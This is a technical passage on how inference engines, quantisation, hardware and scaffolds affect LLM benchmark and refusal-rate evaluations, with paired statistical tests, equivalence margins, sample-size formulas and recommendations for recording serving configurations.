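These tests can show that an endpoint differs from a reference or from its own past, but not why. To attribute the difference to quantisation, an auditor would need to run quantised and unquantised copies of the model with the provider's template, settings and engine, and show that the endpoint matches the quantised copy better. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting quantisation require a correct local deployment, knowledge of the provider's engine, and access to settings such as the seed, which not all providers offer.

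The Llama 4 Maverick case shows that a firm conclusion can require several kinds of evidence. Besides the mismatched answers, two of three replies from the endpoint identified the model as Gemma 4. The endpoint also billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, as Gemma 4 endpoints did, while other Maverick endpoints billed them at 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official FP8 release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from its listings.

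A quantised copy of a model has the same tokeniser as the original, so the token counts match, and it would normally give the same name when asked. Unless the provider discloses the format, an outsider can look only for small shifts in token probabilities, and a new kernel or a different batch size can cause shifts of a similar size.

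## What to pin, record and test when comparing evaluations

An outsider can rarely tell why a hosted model's answers have changed. Evaluators who run their own server can avoid much of this uncertainty by fixing its configuration and recording it. This matters most when they compare two results, such as a model's refusal rates before and after further training. The gap between two measured rates has three parts:

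observed difference = model difference + stack difference + sampling noise

Let r(M, S) be the true rate of a behaviour for model M on serving stack S. If a laboratory tests its old model A on stack 1 and its new model B on stack 2, then, apart from sampling noise, it measures

r(B, 2) − r(A, 1) = [r(B, 1) − r(A, 1)] + [r(B, 2) − r(B, 1)]

The first bracket is the model difference and the second is the stack difference. Drawing more samples reduces noise but changes neither bracket. Running both models on the same stack makes the second bracket zero.

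### A two-point gain from a server change

Pape and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B scored 30.29 per cent on a set of programming problems under SGLang and 32.33 per cent under vLLM. If a laboratory tested the model under SGLang, then renamed it and tested the identical weights under vLLM, it would report a two-point gain that came entirely from the change of server.

Repeating the runs would only make the gain look more certain. The SGLang score was the same for all twelve seeds, and the vLLM score had a standard deviation of 0.38 points, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.1 points. The gap is about four problems out of what seem to be 175, and it might not appear on a different set of problems.

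Using more prompts doesn't help either if the server shifts the outputs for most of them in the same direction, because a larger set can show that the outputs changed but not that the model changed.

The difference between stacks varies by model, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it from every later result. In school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B led the R1-distilled Qwen 7B by 5.8 points when both ran under Transformers and by 12.4 points when both ran under Ollama. If Llama had run under Ollama and the R1 model under Transformers, the R1 model would have led by 4.2 points.

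In tests of AI agents, the stack also includes the machine on which the agent runs its programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks for agents, under six resource limits. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8 to 0.5 per cent of tasks, and the agent could also use approaches that need a lot of memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three percentage points on leaderboards for such tests until the configurations are documented and matched.

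The scaffold, the software that gives an agent its prompts and tools, can matter even more. Epoch AI found that changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### What published papers report

Pape and colleagues also examined how often researchers describe their inference software. They collected more than 35,000 papers from five machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to pick out 9,018 papers that used open models to generate text, and then to search those papers for engine names and links to code. They checked a random subset by hand.

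| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code with an environment file | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| Code without an environment file | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| No usable code and no engine named | 1,717 | 19.0% |
| A link that the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7.4% |

An environment file lists the software a program needs. The 43 per cent is a generous estimate of how many papers identify their engine exactly, because a file can list vLLM without a version number. A later user then gets whichever release is current. These files also rarely record the GPU or cache precision.

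Of the 2,257 papers in the survey that linked to no code, 820 (36 per cent) named their engine. Some of the 1,778 papers with code but no environment file may also name it in the text. The survey gives no total for all papers, because it reports engine names only for those without usable code.

### What government institutes ask for

In an early joint exercise, three government AI institutes found that small differences in method can greatly affect results. The report published by the US standards agency NIST lists quantisation, cloud hosting and hardware among the possible causes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* later announced a draft guide, which was open for public comment until March 2026. The guide recommends voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

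*Best Practice* (2026) gives more specific advice on serving. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The document recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the inference settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. It also recommends recording "any known serving details", because providers can differ in quantisation and context length.

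That leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. The guidance doesn't specifically list the engine release, cache format, attention kernel or GPU. It also mainly covers capability tests, and explicitly excludes refusal tests and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

The Network warns that quantisation, engine bugs and faulty chat templates can degrade a served model. It suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, using an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. A set that small can reveal only severe faults. A model with 90 per cent accuracy answers all five questions correctly 59 per cent of the time, and if its accuracy drops to 80 per cent, it still does so 33 per cent of the time.

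The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. It recommends evaluation software such as Inspect, which logs prompts and responses in a standard way. But a server's response doesn't normally identify its kernels or cache format, so evaluators have to add those details to the log themselves.

### The record for a self-hosted model

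Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, template handling, and any optimisations. The experiments in the earlier sections suggest a somewhat longer list.

| What to fix and record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hash of every model file | Two files labelled "NVFP4" can hold different weights and scale factors |
| Format of the weights and of the activations | "FP4" can mean rounded weights alone or rounded activations as well |
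| Cache format, scale factors and exempt layers | Defaults change between releases, and some models fail with an FP8 cache |
| Container digest and GPU driver | One release number can cover builds with different kernels |
| Attention backend | Changing it alone can alter the text of many answers |
| GPU type, number of GPUs and how they share the model | They affect the choice of kernel and the order of addition |
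| Chat template and the token IDs of a few complete prompts | A duplicate start token cost Llama 3.1 8B 8.3 points in school mathematics under Ollama |
| Every sampler setting, including penalties | Engines fill in missing settings with different defaults |
| Output limit and the share of answers that reached it | A limit can turn longer answers into wrong ones |
| Prefix caching, batch size and number of simultaneous requests | They change the order of addition from one run to the next |

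A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. A container packages a program with its libraries, and its digest is a hash of the whole package. A label such as "latest" can't replace the digest, because the publisher can attach the label to a new package at any time. The GPU driver normally sits outside the container, so it needs its own entry in the record.

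Evaluators should take these values from the running server rather than the command that started it, because the command may contain only `auto` when the engine has selected an FP8 cache. Saving the token IDs that the model receives also reveals any start token missing from the prompt text.

Evaluators should record the build even when a deterministic mode is on, because two deterministic builds can produce different outputs from the same input. Pape and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the score for each question, which lets others make paired comparisons later.

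### The record for a hosted model

Customers of a hosted service can't see most of the items in the table, so they need a different record:

- the provider, the exact model identifier and the time of each request
- every parameter sent, and the programming interface used
- any model revision or "system fingerprint" (a label for the server's configuration) that the service returns
- for a router, the provider that handled each request and whether retries or fallbacks were on
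- the raw response, the input and output token counts, and the reason the answer ended

The interface is on the list because it can change the score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of tool-using agents, differ by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the widely used chat format.

Evaluators can use token counts to detect added instructions, and can detect larger changes by running the tests described earlier before and after the evaluation. Neither method pins the configuration, so Pape and colleagues advise repeating important evaluations of hosted models and treating the results as valid only for the time of testing.

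### Measuring the noise floor

Every pinned stack eventually needs an upgrade, perhaps because a new model won't run on it. Before relying on the new stack, an evaluator can compare it with the old one on a single model:

1. Run the old stack at least twice on the same prompts and count the outcomes that change.
2. Run the new stack on those prompts, with the same number of repeats.
3. Compare the two rates with a paired test.
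4. Check whether the difference lies within a margin chosen before the runs.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) follows most of these steps for Llama 3.1 8B, using 25,282 benchmark questions. The baseline was the BF16 model in vLLM 0.10.0 on eight H100 GPUs. The p-values below are one-sided, so a small value is evidence that accuracy fell.

| Change from the baseline | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value |
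|---|---|---|---|
| None, the same command again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| FP8 cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Running the same command again flipped 330 answers. Changing the engine or the hardware roughly doubled that number without lowering accuracy.

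The two FP8 rows have almost the same number of flips, but only the FP8 cache made the model worse. That loss may be smaller today, because vLLM 0.10.0 predates the fix to the Hopper attention kernel.

### The paired test

Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of a test that the statistician McNemar introduced in 1947. Applied to refusals, let b be the number of prompts that change from refusal to compliance on the new stack, c the number that change the other way, and N the number of prompts. Then

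fall in the refusal rate = (b − c) / N

If the new stack doesn't affect the rate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The test uses only the prompts whose outcomes changed.

For example, suppose the refusal rate on 1,000 prompts falls from 90 to 88 per cent, with 40 refusals lost and 20 gained. Sixty flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 1.3 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 900 refusals with 880 as if they came from separate prompts would get a p-value of 0.15 and probably miss the change.

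Kübler and colleagues count changes in only one direction because they are looking for lost accuracy. A test of refusals should normally count changes in both directions, because a server distorts the comparison whether it makes a model refuse more often or less often.

The method can also expose faults in the engine. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39.5 points under vLLM. The loss was much smaller when the researchers checked the same file under Transformers, which pointed to a bug in vLLM rather than a problem with the quantised weights.

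At a positive temperature, the evaluator needs to sample several answers to each prompt on each stack, calculate the difference between the two stacks' rates for each prompt, and average these differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Twenty answers to each of 50 prompts do not count as 1,000 independent observations, because a new set of 50 prompts could give a quite different result.

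Pairing helps most when the chance of refusal varies widely between prompts. If a model always refuses nine prompts in ten and never refuses the tenth, two runs of the same stack agree on every prompt, so any flip is easy to detect. If it has a 90 per cent chance of refusing each prompt, two runs of the same stack disagree on 18 per cent of prompts on average, and pairing doesn't help.

### Testing for equivalence

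As the refusal studies illustrated, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two stacks are equivalent. The evaluator must also check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the chosen margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. For single answers, the standard error is

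SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

If 40 refusals are lost and 20 gained, the refusal rate falls by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.77. The interval for the fall runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the stacks fail a 3-point margin. If 32 are lost and 28 gained, the interval runs from a rise of 0.9 points to a fall of 1.7, so the stacks pass a 3-point margin but fail a 1-point one.

A difference can be real but small enough to accept. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, an FP8 cache lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The confidence interval, 0.06 to 0.52 points, excludes zero but is well within a 1-point margin.

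The margin should be smaller than the differences between models that the evaluation needs to detect. If a laboratory wants to interpret a 3-point difference between two models, knowing that its stacks agree to within 3 points helps little.

An overall rate can also hide a change in one category of prompts. Kübler and colleagues therefore combine benchmark results in more than one way. One test pools all the flips and works best when a change affects every benchmark. Another uses only the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss and corrects for that selection. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the second test gave 0.01. Because they tested many versions, a single p-value of 0.01 could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check that benchmark again.

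### How many prompts a comparison needs

For a paired test with one answer per prompt, the number of prompts depends on the flip rate f and the size of the change d:

N ≈ [(1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²)) / d]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The table applies the formula to a fall from 90 to 87 per cent. The last two columns give the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when both stacks have a true rate of 90 per cent.

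| Design | Detect a 3-point fall | Show equivalence within 3 points | Show equivalence within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5% of outcomes flip | 430 | 480 | 4,300 |
| Paired, 10% of outcomes flip | 870 | 950 | 8,600 |
| Unpaired | 1,770 per stack | 1,710 per stack | 15,400 per stack |

Cutting the equivalence margin to a third requires nine times as many prompts. Many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts, so they can show equivalence to within a few points at best.

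An evaluator who often compares stacks can save time by dropping prompts whose outcome never flips between repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 had the same outcome every time. Removing those nearly halved the test but kept 89 per cent of the flips that an FP8 cache caused. The shorter set is useful only for comparing stacks, because its average is no longer the model's accuracy on the benchmark. It could also miss a fault that affects only prompts the model used to handle reliably.

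### Zero events in 1,000 samples

Some evaluations look for behaviour so rare that they may never observe it, such as an agent sabotaging a task. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in 1,000 independent samples is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.30%

If an event occurs in 0 of 1,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 3,000 events. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 samples without an event.

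Finding no instances of a behaviour on either the old or the new stack is weak evidence that the two are equivalent. If the new stack raised the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a run of 1,000 samples would contain no instances 37 per cent of the time. Where the service provides log-probabilities, tracking the probability of the tokens that begin the behaviour could reveal such a shift with far fewer samples.

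### Pinned bugs

One objection to pinning is that it preserves faults. A laboratory that pinned a vLLM build from before the Hopper repair would have kept running evaluations with a broken attention kernel, and its results on long prompts would have been consistently wrong.

This is a good reason not to keep one build forever, but an unpinned server can have the same bug without anyone knowing when it was introduced or fixed. If the laboratory has recorded the build, it can identify the affected results and rerun them. Occasionally checking the pinned stack against a second engine would also catch some faults that repeated runs can't.

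Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, propose a shared, versioned specification that could change over time. They compare it to graphics card testing, where reviewers use the same computer and driver for every card and don't compare scores across drivers. A laboratory following this rule keeps its stack fixed throughout a comparison, and after an upgrade reruns any older model it still wants to compare.

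### Comparison and deployment

Another objection is that a single fixed configuration may not match any that people use. A model tested in BF16 with one request at a time may be deployed with FP4 weights, a compressed cache and hundreds of simultaneous users.

Zhu and colleagues answer this by separating the comparison of models from the comparison of finished products. A fixed stack can show whether a new model refuses more often than its predecessor, even if products run on different stacks. But to support a claim that a product refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, the evaluator has to test it on the stack that the product uses.

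Testing a single stack is not enough for an open model that many companies run in different ways, but the evaluator can choose several common stacks in advance and report each result. If the refusal rates on four stacks are 91, 90, 89 and 72 per cent, the average of 85.5 describes none of them, and the 72 most needs an explanation. Pape and colleagues similarly suggest that leaderboards test models on both a reference engine and a fast one.

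Evaluators need to choose the stacks before seeing any scores, because picking the highest-scoring stack afterwards would inflate the result. Pape and colleagues found no evidence that researchers deliberately select stacks this way.

Using the same configuration for every model can also favour one over another, as with the tool format that helped Qwen2.5-Coder and hurt Llama 3.2. The Network recommends scoring every model the same way but lets prompts and inference settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A reasonable compromise is to fix the engine, precision and hardware, and give each model the template and sampler settings that its developer recommends. Any further tuning should use prompts that are not in the final test.

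### Comparing models that nobody outside can pin

Hosted models are the hardest to compare, because a customer can't keep the provider's serving stack fixed. Alternating requests between the old and new models over several days at least exposes both to similar traffic and outages. Anthropic has noticed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server delays, but has not measured the effect formally.

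A provider may run its two models on different hardware or at different precisions, so alternating the requests doesn't make the stacks equal. The result compares two services during those days. That may be what a customer choosing between them needs, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' weights.

If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the evaluator has only the responses saved from it. Any difference between those and the new model's responses combines the effect of the new model with the effects of every change to the service since the first test, and no statistical method can separate them. Evaluators of open models can keep the weights and the container, and rerun the old model when they need it.
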